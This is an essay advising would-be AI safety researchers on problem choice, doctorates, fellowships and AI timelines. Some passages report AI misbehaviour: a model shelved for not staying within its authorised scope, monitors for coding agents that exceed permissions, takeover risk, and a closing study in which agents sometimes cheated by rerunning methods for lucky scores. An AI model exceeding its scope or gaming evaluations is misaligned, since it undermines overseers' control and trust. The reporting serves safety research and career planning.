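Suppose companies will release a powerful AI system once every problem they can see is solved. Researchers are on course to solve a legible problem, which companies can see, in 2032 and an illegible one, which they can't, in 2035. The companies would then release the system in 2032, three years too early. If more people work on the legible problem and solve it in 2030, the release comes five years too early. If someone instead gets companies to understand the illegible problem before 2032, they wait until 2035 to release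 the system.

The dates are invented, but they show why Dai considers making illegible problems legible even more important than solving them. Leaders are unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem they don't know they have. He recommends that people work on illegible problems and, above all, on explaining them. Researchers who succeed should then consider moving on, he argues, because further work on a problem that has become legible can do harm if other problems remain illegible. He thinks organisations tend to stay with a problem out of momentum.

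Dai gave examples of legible problems, such as models that help terrorists build biological weapons, but left illegible ones out of the essay because he expected most readers to misunderstand them or dismiss them as unreal. When commenters complained, he published a list of problems he had tried to make more legible over the years, some of which had become so. He also pointed to philosophical questions about alignment, and to a philosopher who thought them important but found little interest in them among AI researchers. Dai suggested that the most important illegible problem might be that leaders don't realise they shouldn't base their decisions on legible problems alone.

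Hendrycks and Mazeika briefly considered a similar objection in 2022, that safety work could create a false sense of security and lead to earlier deployment. They answered that many companies clearly lacked credible safety efforts at the time, but that people should guard against this risk in future.

### Whether leaders hold back

Several commenters on Dai's essay doubted the first step of his argument. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push leaders to deploy a system even if someone had clearly shown them that it had a 20% chance of catastrophic, unsolved safety problems.

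Decisions in 2026 provide evidence on both sides. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is close to what Dai assumes, because the company could see a problem and gave up a release because of it.

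OpenAI's handling of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, also fits his account. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI identified it as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber attacks, but began to release it days later, after adding a safeguard against this visible danger. According to the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. If a safety researcher now found a reliable way to keep GPT-6.1 Astra within its authorised scope, OpenAI would presumably release that model sooner too.

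Anthropic's decision suggests the opposite. In February, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's leaders could therefore know that safeguards were inadequate and still continue because a rival was close behind. However, dropping the pledge isn't the same as releasing a model known to be unsafe, and the pledge covered development as well as release.

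Together these cases suggest that some leaders delay release over some visible problems, particularly when their own tests reveal a failure, but that competition limits how long they will wait. Dai says that people who think most legible problems don't delay anything can replace "legible" in his argument with "actually likely to hold up deployment", and the conclusion then applies to those problems. This keeps the argument valid but makes it cover fewer projects. It also weakens his recommendation, because if leaders ignore problems they understand, solving those problems doesn't hasten release, but making another problem legible won't delay it either.

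### Work on problems that companies can already see

One commenter applied this to Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher whose move to Anthropic had prompted Dai's essay. The commenter thought a poor model specification (the document that describes how a company's models should behave) was extremely unlikely to make Anthropic slow down. Without Carlsmith's help, the specification would be worse and dangerously capable AI would arrive just as soon, so the second step of Dai's argument fails for a problem like this.

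The same commenter argued that the most valuable time for safety work is probably just before AI becomes dangerously capable, when researchers can produce the failures in experiments and test their solutions. Those experiments will make the problems both easier to solve and more legible. Dai had compared problems of equal tractability, but a student rarely gets that choice. She might make real progress on a visible failure and none on an obscure one.

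Work on a problem that leaders can see may also help solve one that is hidden from them. In Dai's reading, Christiano defends RLHF on the grounds that researchers may have to align current models before they can align systems too capable for people to judge. Dai would reply by questioning how promising that route is and asking whether there are problems even less legible to leaders that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

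People who accept the argument can still disagree about what it implies, because a problem may be obvious to some audiences but not others. Dai tends to count most technical safety work as legible. Many technical researchers may think that executives and policymakers don't yet understand the problems they work on, so by Dai's own logic they should continue. Some may expect those problems to become obvious as AI improves, in which case having solutions ready matters more than explaining the problems now. A commenter added that trying to solve a partly legible problem is probably a good way to help people understand it.

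Choosing problems because they are obscure is also risky. A sceptical commenter suggested that legibility might correlate with importance, in which case Dai's advice would lead scarce researchers into fruitless introspection. A student who thinks she has found an illegible problem should be able to say what would go wrong if a company deployed a system without solving it.

### Safety work with commercial value

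Another objection to both Hendrycks and Dai is that useful safety work nearly always helps someone sell AI, because customers also want systems that do what they ask. One commenter on Dai's essay claimed that every newly understood alignment problem will end up feeding capability research once it is widely known. Another argued that every advance in alignment would then be bad, and considered that a reason to think Dai was being too paranoid.

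If the objection is right, a researcher who refuses all commercially useful work may find no useful work to do. Christiano worried that if a field avoided every problem whose solution would make AI more useful, and perhaps engineering altogether, its members would lack the experience to put their ideas into practice. Fear of advancing capabilities can also keep individuals from useful work. A commenter on Dai's essay thought this fear had done more to reduce opportunities for safety than to slow AI, though another had the opposite impression and doubted that anyone could study the question without bias.

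The claim that there are no exceptions is too strong. Adversarial training for images made models worse at their ordinary task, and power-averseness would restrict what a model can do. The objection is still strong against a rule that safety research must have no commercial value, but it is much weaker against Hendrycks and Mazeika's less strict requirement that safety should improve by more than capability. The commenter who saw no exceptions came close to that requirement, saying that Dai's advice amounts to choosing research that helps safety more than capability.

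A student can use this comparison before she starts. Suppose she wants to build a monitor that detects when a coding agent exceeds its permissions. If it only runs on a finished model, it probably won't make the model more capable, but it may make the product safe enough to sell. She would need to ask whether the company was about to build the same monitor, and which dangers the monitor would miss once the agent was on sale. If the company would have had its own version a month later, she has brought the release forward by at most a month. Her monitor may still be worth building if it catches failures that the company's would have missed.

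## Building skill and standing first: the case for and against a doctorate

The student's monitor will help only if she can build a good one. Early in her career, she may lack the skill to do so, or to tell a useful monitor from a useless one. Some advisers therefore tell newcomers to choose their first projects mainly for what they will learn, and to expect most of their impact later. A doctorate is the standard way to do this, but people in AI safety disagree about whether it is a good one.

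### Learning to lead research

Adam Gleave, a safety researcher who enjoyed his own doctorate, makes the fullest case for doing one. He thinks AI safety is short of *research leads*, people who come up with research ideas, pick the best ones and decide how to respond to the results. A newcomer has to learn this by testing ideas and seeing which ones fail. Testing one can easily take six months, so she may find out only twice a year whether her judgement was good.

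An experienced supervisor can often tell a student straight away that an idea looks like a dead end, and why. If she proposes an idea every week, she gets about 25 expert opinions in the time it would take her to test one. Gleave advises her to learn to predict what several good researchers would say, including postdocs and older students. At some point she will start to disagree with them, which he takes as a sign that she is becoming a research lead. But a supervisor's opinion doesn't replace a test, and it is probably most reliable about problems like those the supervisor has already worked on and least reliable about a danger that the whole department has ignored.

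Gleave thinks other jobs offer less of this practice. Companies often set research directions from the top, and so do many safety non-profits, whose staff may be too junior to teach much. An independent researcher can work on anything but has to persuade someone to mentor her regularly. Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour of this every other week.

He doesn't think most people in AI safety should do a doctorate. Someone who wants to be excellent at running experiments will learn faster as an engineer on a great team, and a doctorate is of limited use in communications or operations. He also warns against comparing whole career paths, because the best option on one path usually beats a middling option on another. An engineering job at a top safety non-profit probably beats a doctorate in a low-ranked department where nobody works on safety. Becoming a research lead takes about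 five years, so the case for a doctorate also depends on how much time is left.

Gleave's evidence is mostly his own experience. He believes doctorates have a better record than the alternatives, but says admissions may explain much of the difference. A department that admits the most promising applicants will produce good researchers even if it teaches them little. In 2023, 80,000 Hours called the doctorate practically the default for future research leads, but added that people also move into that role from engineering jobs.

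### What a doctorate supplies

The right doctoral programme can depend on why someone wants the degree. *How to PhD*, by an MIT student who works on catastrophic biological risks, gives two invented examples. Kevin wants to run organisations and needs officials to take him seriously, so he should find the shortest programme at a famous university and put almost no effort into his courses. Anita wants to lead a laboratory and already has a first-author paper in *Nature*, but she has only done computational work, so she should join a group that can teach her laboratory methods, even if it takes longer. The MIT student advises applicants to decide in advance which benefits they would give up, and is wary of people who want a doctorate because it seems to keep every option open.

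A doctorate helps build research judgement and provides the credential required for a professorship. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, written in late 2024 for junior safety researchers, adds that large organisations often rely on degrees because they can't assess technical ability themselves, and that government agencies rely on them more than start-ups do.

A doctorate can also give someone several years of pay and considerable freedom to choose a topic. An independent researcher may have as much freedom, but usually lives on short grants that had become harder to get by 2024. Doctoral students' freedom varies widely, though. Some professors hire students for a specific project funded by a grant they won, and others reject most of their students' ideas.

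For some applicants, the deciding benefit is a visa. A commenter on the 2024 post called higher education one of the easiest ways to get long-term permission to work in the United States, though the rules may have changed since then. MATS offers immigration support for its Berkeley office, but its fellowship lasts weeks rather than years.

A doctoral place may also have more counterfactual impact than a job. If the student turns down a post at a safety organisation, the organisation will probably hire someone else who cares about safety, whereas a doctoral place she turns down may go to someone with no interest in the subject. This argument comes from *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, whose author started a doctorate in technical AI safety in Germany and quit.

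### The case against

The former student still thinks a doctorate is right for some people, but has several objections. A doctorate takes three to seven years, depending on the country. Most papers never affect anything outside academia, whereas someone inside an AI company can put a solution into use. Company researchers also hear about safety problems as they arise, while academics may invent a problem, convince themselves that it matters and spend years on it. Students often work alone on hard projects with little encouragement, which harms many people's mental health. Gleave agrees about the mental health problems, though he suspects they may be as bad among independent researchers and at some non-profits.

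The objection about adoption is weaker for fundamental research. The former student accepts that people doing such work shouldn't expect anyone to use it immediately, because it provides material for later breakthroughs.

Both sides value fast feedback but disagree about whether doctoral students get it. Gleave counts the supervisor's opinions as feedback, while the former student looks to outcomes and points out that a student may wait months or years to learn whether a journal or conference accepted her work or anyone used it. Meanwhile, she may have one meeting a week with a supervisor who isn't an expert in her area. The former student also compares peer review to a random number generator, whereas *The role of academia in AI Safety* says that publishing itself provides tight feedback.

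This disagreement is hard to settle in general, but an applicant can look into her own case. She can ask a supervisor's current and past students how often they meet with the supervisor and what happens when they disagree. The MIT student recommends checking whether junior members of the group have started their own projects and become first authors on the resulting papers. If none of them has, she is unlikely to get much practice at leading research there.

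People also disagree about how much a bad supervisor matters. One critic told Gleave that many doctorates teach poor methods and obscure writing, and sometimes encourage fraud. The critic argued that almost any other job would be better preparation unless the supervisor does clear, honest work. Gleave agreed that applicants should hold out for such a supervisor, and thought there were enough of them. But he had seen plenty of people become good researchers under supervisors who fell short, because they also learned from courses, colleagues and reviewers. He acknowledged that these people might have done well anyway.

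Lack of computing power is a more specific problem, which the former student calls "medium-sized". A university researcher can often show that an idea works on a small model, but someone with a larger budget then has to like it enough to try it on a big one. Work on interpretability, benchmarks, theory and attempts to make models misbehave is less affected, and universities can afford to run frontier models or train them slightly further. Even so, the former student regularly dropped ideas for lack of computing power. Academics also can't buy access to the internals of a company's unreleased model. A researcher quoted in Transformer says that some academics feel their work is less relevant without such access, though Transformer treats this as partly a matter of perception.

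The former student also disputes the value of the degree, arguing that employers in machine learning and AI safety mostly look at what a person has done, and that the leaders of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degree. Gleave's impression is that most research leads at company laboratories have a doctorate. Both can be true, since a doctorate can be common among research leads without being necessary. Neither shows what the doctorate contributed, because the two team leaders are exceptional and the people with doctorates may have been exceptional before they started.

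The long commitment may be less of a problem than it sounds, because a student can leave. Before starting, the former student planned to reassess the doctorate later, and left after finding that the work had become unhappy, unproductive and of doubtful impact. But many people who should quit don't, because quitting feels like failure. Quitting can also upset a supervisor, which the 2024 post warns could have bad effects on other people in AI safety. The option to leave therefore helps a student only if she would actually use it.

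### Fellowships, engineering and independent research

Someone who decides against a doctorate, or wants to delay one, can apply for a fellowship, a short programme for doing a research project with a mentor. Fellowships are hard to get into. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, which uses its own admissions records, 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and 126 (5.7%) received offers. In MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about a quarter of the applicants reported having applied before.

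| Route | Length | Money | Getting in | What people do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 3–7 years | Usually a stipend | About 10% at UK doctoral centres in AI (a commenter's figure, 2024) | No comparable figure |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals, travel and $8,000 a month for computing | 5.7% for the summer 2026 programme | 80% of those who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security |
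| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing | No published rate | Over 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic to work full-time on safety |

The acceptance rates don't show which route is easiest, because different people apply to each. The former student thinks reasonably good doctoral programmes are often easier to get into than safety organisations. But 80,000 Hours warned in 2023 that applicants for machine-learning doctorates would probably need a few publications and good references, which could mean spending a year or two as a research assistant first.

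Both fellowships report their own figures on what fellows do afterwards and use them to attract applicants. MATS limited its 80% figure to alumni who finished before 2025, but later gave about the same figure for alumni in general. Anthropic says it has also helped many more fellows into safety jobs elsewhere. Neither compares its fellows with similar applicants it rejected, so the figures can't show how many would have found safety work without the programme.

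People who complete a fellowship seem to value the standing it gives them nearly as much as the training. In a MATS survey from the third quarter of 2025, 32 alumni said the fellowship had increased their technical or research skill, 30 that it had strengthened their CV, 24 that it had given them professional connections, and 21 that they had got a reference from their mentor. MATS's written summary puts connections and CVs first, which contradicts its table. The 123 respondents were self-selected, and MATS thinks they were disproportionately its more successful alumni.

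A fellowship is much too short to replace the practice Gleave describes, but it can help someone decide whether she wants that practice. It may also give her the paper and references she needs to apply for a doctorate. In one early group of Anthropic fellows, over 80% produced papers. People also join such programmes during or after a doctorate. Of the 60 participants in MATS's summer 2023 programme, 10% were partway through one and 13% had finished one.

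An engineering post gives a newcomer more time than a fellowship does. Gleave thinks people usually learn engineering faster and better in a company than in a university, so a year or two there can be a good start even for someone who later wants a doctorate. She should choose a post where she can publish and earn a strong recommendation, and avoid getting used to the salary. 80,000 Hours put the median pay of a San Francisco software engineer at $222,000 in 2020, which gives an idea of the pay cut she would take on leaving for a doctorate.

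Independent research is easy to start but hard to learn from, because it doesn't require a supervisor. It is a common fallback. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 participants what they might otherwise have done, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% said the same work with one. Gleave thinks the lack of a mentor matters less in interpretability, where experiments produce results quickly, than in areas where it takes months to find out whether a project is working.

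### A thesis on another subject

A student may find an excellent supervisor who has no interest in AI safety. In *AGI safety career advice*, Ngo (2023) thought this would be common, because most of the best researchers and mentors were not yet working on alignment. He advised newcomers to make finding the best possible mentor their main priority. But because doctorates are long and time may be short, he also wanted the mentor to be excited about supervising at least some alignment-relevant research.

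The skills of running a project carry over well to safety research. A student who has spent two years on recommendation systems can write and debug code, predict which ideas will work and defend her results to sceptical reviewers, but she has had much less practice judging whether a result matters for safety. Gleave considers this gap one of the main weaknesses of doctoral training, since academic incentives have little to do with real-world impact. He suggests compensating with safety conferences, internships and reading groups in which people argue over one researcher's plans.

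The MIT student recommends looking for a field structured like the one a student hopes to enter. Fields differ in how settled their methods and basic questions are, and in whether people make progress mainly by thinking, reading the latest papers, or running experiments. So a student who hopes to work on the theory of agents might learn more from an unsettled area of mathematics than from a large software project, even if the project was nominally about AI.

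Someone preparing for experimental work has less reason to spend years on foundations. Ngo observes that people from physics and mathematics often don't realise how much shallower deep learning is than their own fields. First-year undergraduate mathematics is enough to begin, and coding matters much more. He recommends reproducing published experiments and then trying to extend them.

MATS uses rough numbers for how well past work transfers when it assesses applicants to its experimental track. A language model scores them on research skills (50% of the total), technical execution (35%) and soft skills (15%). MATS then multiplies the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience directly matches the projects they have applied for, by 0.85 if it is adjacent and by 0.6 if it is distant. If three applicants with direct, adjacent and distant experience each scored 80 out of 100 on everything,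 their totals would be 80, 74 and 64 respectively. An unrelated thesis still counts for a good deal, particularly since the technical score isn't reduced. However, the multipliers are MATS's choice and don't measure how well people from distant fields go on to do.

A student can sometimes find a safety problem within her supervisor's topic. If her supervisor has a grant to diagnose diseases from scans, for example, she could study how to make the system report when a scan is too unlike its training data for its answer to be reliable. This would improve the medical system and address a problem that also arises in AI safety. She may have no room to do this if the grant fixes the method and the results in advance. Gleave suggests keeping a list of ideas, turning the best into proposals of one or two pages, and showing them to safety researchers, who can comment on the theory of change, and to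 other AI researchers, who can comment on whether the project is feasible and technically interesting. A project that satisfies both groups is a good one to take to her supervisor.

### "This will teach me"

A student who chooses an unrelated topic can be tempted to exaggerate its relevance. The doctoral guide's advice is to say "this will teach me" instead. That advice comes from an email by Critch, which a correspondent published in 2018 as *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers*.

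Critch was worried about telling people who care about safety to go into ordinary AI research, mainly because he feared they would feel pressure to pretend, to themselves or others, that their work was relevant to safety. Companies and departments would then fill up with people who were "concerned about safety", and everyone would assume that somebody was dealing with the problem. This worried him more than the possibility that they would speed up AI.

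Critch had seen this in other fields. Some environmentalists told themselves they were working on climate change while studying the roots of an arbitrary tree species. When he asked how their research would help, they said it seemed relevant somehow, or described a long chain of steps that might each help with the next. Other climate scientists had at least roughly estimated their chance of discovering a bacterium that could safely remove carbon from the air. Critch was happy for society to fund the study of obscure roots, as long as people called it intellectual freedom rather than climate work.

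Critch's advice to an individual student was more encouraging. She should get into a good graduate school and not worry at first about whether her work is useful to anyone else, because what she needs to learn may be quite different from what the field needs to know. Once she can contribute, she should start choosing projects for their effects on the world.

A student who follows this advice can still deceive herself, because "this will teach me" can be a rationalisation too. If she already knows how to train image classifiers, she won't learn much from training another. To guard against this, she can write down what she expects to learn and check six months later whether she learned it. Critch gives no test for when a student is ready to contribute, so she could keep preparing indefinitely.

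*How to succeed as an early-stage researcher*, by someone finishing a doctorate in AI governance, gives nearly the opposite advice. A new researcher doesn't yet know what has impact, so she should act like an entrepreneur and produce research that her community wants. This would give her outside feedback, which private study lacks. But she would be relying on other people's judgement of what matters, and they may mostly want whatever is fashionable. The advice works better if she does research for a few people whose judgement she has reason to trust.

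### Whether people make the turn

The opposite danger is that a student who postpones safety work sincerely intends to return to it but never does. The MIT student warns that academic incentives "will poison your brain", even if you are one of the best people. Someone who spends years competing for publications and prestige may come to want them for their own sake. She may also lose touch with the people who would have told her what mattered, and end up less useful than when she started.

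A student's taste may change even if her motives don't. A doctorate is partly meant to retrain her intuitions. But if no supervisor works on the question she cares about, she may take up a neighbouring one and gradually come to believe it was the important question all along. This is most dangerous where the field has little expertise in her original question, because her first instincts may have been better than her teachers'.

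A doctoral student in machine learning at Berkeley replied to the MIT student that incentives are bad everywhere. He had worked in finance, where the goal of making money is unusually clear. One firm paid its teams according to their profits divided by the riskiness of their strategies. Teams swapped strategies so that each looked less risky, which raised their pay without changing the firm's overall position. He recommended first deciding what you want to do, then finding a place that happens to reward it. He thought a doctorate constrains people fairly little, because students are hard to fire and can often choose their examiners. He accepted that students face pressure to publish and make a name, but expected similar pressure from companies and funders.

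The MIT student answered that a researcher could instead ask an altruistic funder to pay for exactly the work she thinks is important. That would fit her aims better than a university or a company would, but she would need a good idea first, and she might want to do a doctorate to find one.

Nobody seems to have tracked how many students who began unrelated doctorates intending to move into safety later did so. The nearest evidence comes from people who had already completed a safety fellowship. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports a survey of alumni from MATS's first four programmes. Of the 72 who responded (46% of alumni), 78% said they were working on alignment or control, or researching alignment independently. The true share could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the non-respondents did such work, to about 90%, if all of them did.

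A few alumni moved the other way. MATS lists one who had joined Anthropic's pretraining team, which does the main training of its models, and another who combined pretraining with alignment. The numbers are small, but the survey covers people who had chosen safety research and met others who did it. A student who spends five years in a department where nobody discusses safety may well be more likely to leave the field.

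She can at least make drifting easier to notice. Gleave suggests moving towards independent work on her own ideas after the first year or two. She could set a deadline around then for a proposal that a safety researcher outside her department thinks is worth doing and that her supervisor will let her pursue. If she has a worthwhile proposal but her supervisor won't allow it, she has a reason to look for another supervisor. If she no longer wants to write one, she should ask whether she changed her mind about AI risk or just got used to the rewards of another field.

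## How much time is left, and how much of the research AI will do

Someone who spends four or five years learning to do research needs time afterward to use what they learned. Two advisers who agree about what a doctorate teaches can still disagree about whether to start one if one expects AI to transform the world by 2030 and the other by 2050. The same disagreement can arise over whether to work on a theoretical question that might take ten years to answer. Advisers also need to consider that AI systems may take over large parts of research well before they transform anything else.

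### When a year of work is worth most

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the same work can be worth many times more in one year than in another. One reason to wait is that the further ahead we look, the harder it is to predict which work will be needed, so someone who starts later can choose better. A person who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may learn afterwards that the danger lay elsewhere, that regulation mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway.

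Ord described four effects that favour starting early.

- Course setting. If a field is going in the wrong direction, correcting it sooner saves more wasted effort.
- Self-improvement. A skill learned at the start of a career is useful for more years than one learned in the middle.
- Growth. An hour spent recruiting people early on could produce a hundred hours of work later, because some recruits go on to recruit others.
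- Serial depth. Some research has to happen in sequence, as a builder has to finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. Ord was least sure of this effect, since the business examples he knew of lasted a couple of years at most.

He concluded that people should spend the early years mainly on setting direction and building general-purpose resources, such as skill, money and influence, and leave most work on specific dangers until later. He thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be less than a tenth as valuable as the same research done later. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is real or gives a subject academic credibility, but he valued it for its instrumental relevance.

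In 2014, Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, while the median among the most prominent researchers was 2050. He therefore thought most of the risk from AI was at least 25 to 35 years away. Twelve of those years have passed and many forecasts now predict human-level AI sooner, so his argument supports more targeted work than it did then. *“Endgame safety” for AGI* also criticises people who say resources should move away from current safety research because the last researchers before AGI will know more about how it works.

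### A break-even point for training

Simple algebra shows how much time training needs to pay off. Suppose training takes *d* years. A student produces research at rate *r* while she trains and at rate *k* afterwards, compared with a rate of 1 if she starts work now without training. Let *T* be the number of years until further research stops mattering. If she starts now, she produces *T* units of research. If she trains first, she produces *rd* units during training and *k*(*T* − *d*) units afterwards. Training therefore produces more when

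*rd* + *k*(*T* − *d*) > *T*, which rearranges to *T* > *d*(*k* − *r*)/(*k* − 1),

as long as *k* is greater than 1. If training takes four years, she works at half the normal rate during it, and she is three times as productive afterwards, the break-even point is 4 × 2.5 / 2 = 5 years. With exactly five years left, she produces five units either way. With ten years left, she produces 20 units if she trains and 10 if she doesn't.

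The result depends heavily on *k*, which is hard to know in advance. If training makes her only one and a half times as productive, the break-even point rises from five years to eight. The result also depends on how much useful research she does as a student. With the original *k*, the break-even point would be six years if she did none, and four years, the length of the training, if she worked at the full rate throughout.

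The formula leaves out several things that could change the answer. It assumes that someone who starts now never improves. If she instead reached a rate of 2 after four years on the job, training would break even at six years. The formula also leaves out the risk that a student drifts into another field, and the option to drop out if the outlook changes. It assigns no value to work done after the horizon, which is too low if people can still use her results then.

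The calculation also leaves out that research done this year may be worth more than research done in ten years, because the field is smaller now. If each year's work is worth 20% more than the next year's, the break-even point in the first example rises from 5 years to about 5.7. At 40%, it rises to about 7.7. Neglectedness therefore makes training less attractive, but if training really would triple someone's productivity, this matters less than whether she has five years left or fifteen.

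### What the forecasts predict

Nobody can supply a reliable figure for *T*. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026) compares several forecasts and gives the definition behind each. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026), David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute makes a forecast specifically for alignment research, starting with well-specified technical work such as implementing a method from a paper. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* uses the AI Futures Project's model for forecasting automated coding to estimate when AI could replace alignment researchers. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* mentions OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), covers the later end of the range.

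| Who | What AI would be able to do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Nearly all well-specified technical work in alignment | September 2026 to March 2027 |
| OpenAI (a target) | Work as an automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the *AI 2027* scenario | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030 |
| AI Futures model, as applied in *Desiderata* | Replace alignment researchers, if that is as hard as replacing an AGI project's coders | About 2031 |
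| Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster | Learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | Median 2032 |
| Ord | Take over the world if misaligned, and double the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038 |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI | Do all remote work | Median 2045 |
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | Beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

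Several of these forecasts could come true together. An AI could write nearly all research code in 2027 and still do badly at one non-physical occupation in 2049. Two dates matter most to a student choosing a topic: when AI can do the work she is training for, and when AI becomes dangerous enough that the research has to be ready. Both could come long before the date in the last row of the table.

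The medians also don't show how uncertain the forecasters are. Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, gives an 80% range from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's runs from three to a hundred years. He argues that everyone should have a similarly broad range, and plan for all of it, because informed people disagree so much. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he still considered transformative AI likely to be a decade away.

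Comparing the break-even point with the median is a mistake when the range of possible timelines is broad. Suppose a student thinks there is a 70% chance that she has three years and a 30% chance that she has fifteen. She will probably run out of time before finishing four years of training. But with the figures from the first example, her expected output is 11.6 units if she trains and 6.6 if she starts now, because in the longer scenario she gets eleven years of highly productive work. Starting now would be the better choice only if a unit of research were nearly six times as valuable in the three-year scenario as in the fifteen-year one.

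### The years in which a person can matter most

Research might well do more good if AGI comes soon, because fewer people will have had time to prepare. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends multiplying the probability of each scenario by the good someone could do in it, which it calls leverage. It compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research and development by 2027, 2035 and 2045. The risk of AI taking over is higher and the work is more neglected when there is less time, but more time lets people build up money, skills and understanding.

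Forethought roughly estimates that work against AI takeover has the highest leverage if AI research becomes fully automated in two to ten years. Direct work has the most leverage towards the shorter end of that range and funding towards the longer end, because it is hard to spend billions of dollars well quickly. Forethought also estimates that a future without a takeover would be 30–50% better in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a very early transition carries a greater risk of a few people seizing power. A researcher would therefore have to cut takeover risk by up to 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good as a one-point cut in the 2035 scenario.

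Forethought expects researchers and policymakers who already know the field well to meet that condition, but a beginner may not. *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* addresses people who abandon their other plans for projects that would help only if AGI comes soon, although many of them lack the experience to contribute much by then. It suggests that they give a probability to each of three arrival dates (2027, 2032 and 2042), write the best plan for each date, estimate how much each plan would reduce the risk if AGI came on that date, and choose the plan with the highest product of probability and risk reduction.

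This exercise can lead someone with years of training left to plan for a date she considers less likely, if she could do far more good by then. But taken literally, it means evaluating each plan only in the scenario it was made for. Suppose a student thinks 2032 and 2042 are equally likely. Her plan for 2032 would do four units of good by 2032 and five by 2042, while her plan for 2042 would do nothing by 2032 and six by 2042. The second plan scores higher on its own date, six to four, but the first does more good on average, 4.5 units to 3. Estimating how each plan would do in every scenario is safer.

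Alex Lawsen (2023), in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines*, thinks people spend too much effort calculating how AI timelines should affect that decision. Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, used a forecast with a median AGI date of July 2027 and assumed that work after AGI would be worthless. Even so, a career delayed by six years would keep about 45% of its value, so a doctorate that slightly more than doubled someone's impact would be worth the delay. He thinks how well a programme suits someone can easily make that much difference. He adds that doctoral students often do useful research, so treating the degree as six years of lost work is badly wrong.

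One commenter replied that this calculation understates the urgency. He estimated that AI safety was growing by at least 40% a year and might still be growing by 10–20% a year when the danger arrived. If so, a year spent building up the field now could be worth three to ten times as much as a year a decade later. He added that 100 people working for one year can't match 10 people working for ten years when each result depends on the last. Someone who thought short, medium and long timelines equally likely might therefore put 70% of her effort into preparing for short ones.

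Lawsen answered that other omitted factors favour waiting: a doctorate mostly replaces a person's least experienced years of work, experienced research leads may become more useful as many newcomers join the field, and researchers who work closer to AGI will know better what it looks like. Another commenter argued that shorter timelines should still mean fewer doctorates overall, even if personal fit matters a lot. The two positions are compatible, because if the time available shrinks, people for whom the decision was close should stop applying, while those a doctorate suits extremely well can still go ahead.

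Ord's more recent figures also suggest that slow projects can still be worthwhile. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. He guesses that if someone's best option before considering timelines takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains her best option about half the time after she considers them. But he agrees that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

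### What AI researchers can already do

The formula also assumes that only training changes a researcher's productivity. But AI could make one skill more valuable and another worthless while she is still learning. Two studies from summer 2026 suggest which skills AI is most likely to affect. Both relied mainly on the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but their results were very different.

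In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published by Anthropic in August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten known problems to fix, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They searched the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model, and shared results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. The methods were scored on three to five benchmarks, and the agents never saw the test questions.

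On all ten problems, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had not been told about. Gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 people who had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. These researchers spent up to eight hours developing their ideas and contributed 30 of them on seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the graphics processors, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

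The contest was uneven because the human researchers couldn't see their results and try again, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 attempts, so luck raised its score. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct comparison. Their check on side effects could only detect drops in instruction-following of roughly 11 to 13 percentage points or more, so the trained models passed even though they followed instructions less well in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A monitor found cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score. None of these attempts became a reported result.

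People had also already done much of the hard work by defining the problems, building the benchmarks and writing the papers that the agents read. On the flattery problem, 98% of the agents' methods followed an approach already in the literature. In a single test run, the agents achieved 20.7% of the possible improvement without the literature review, compared with 29.4% with it.

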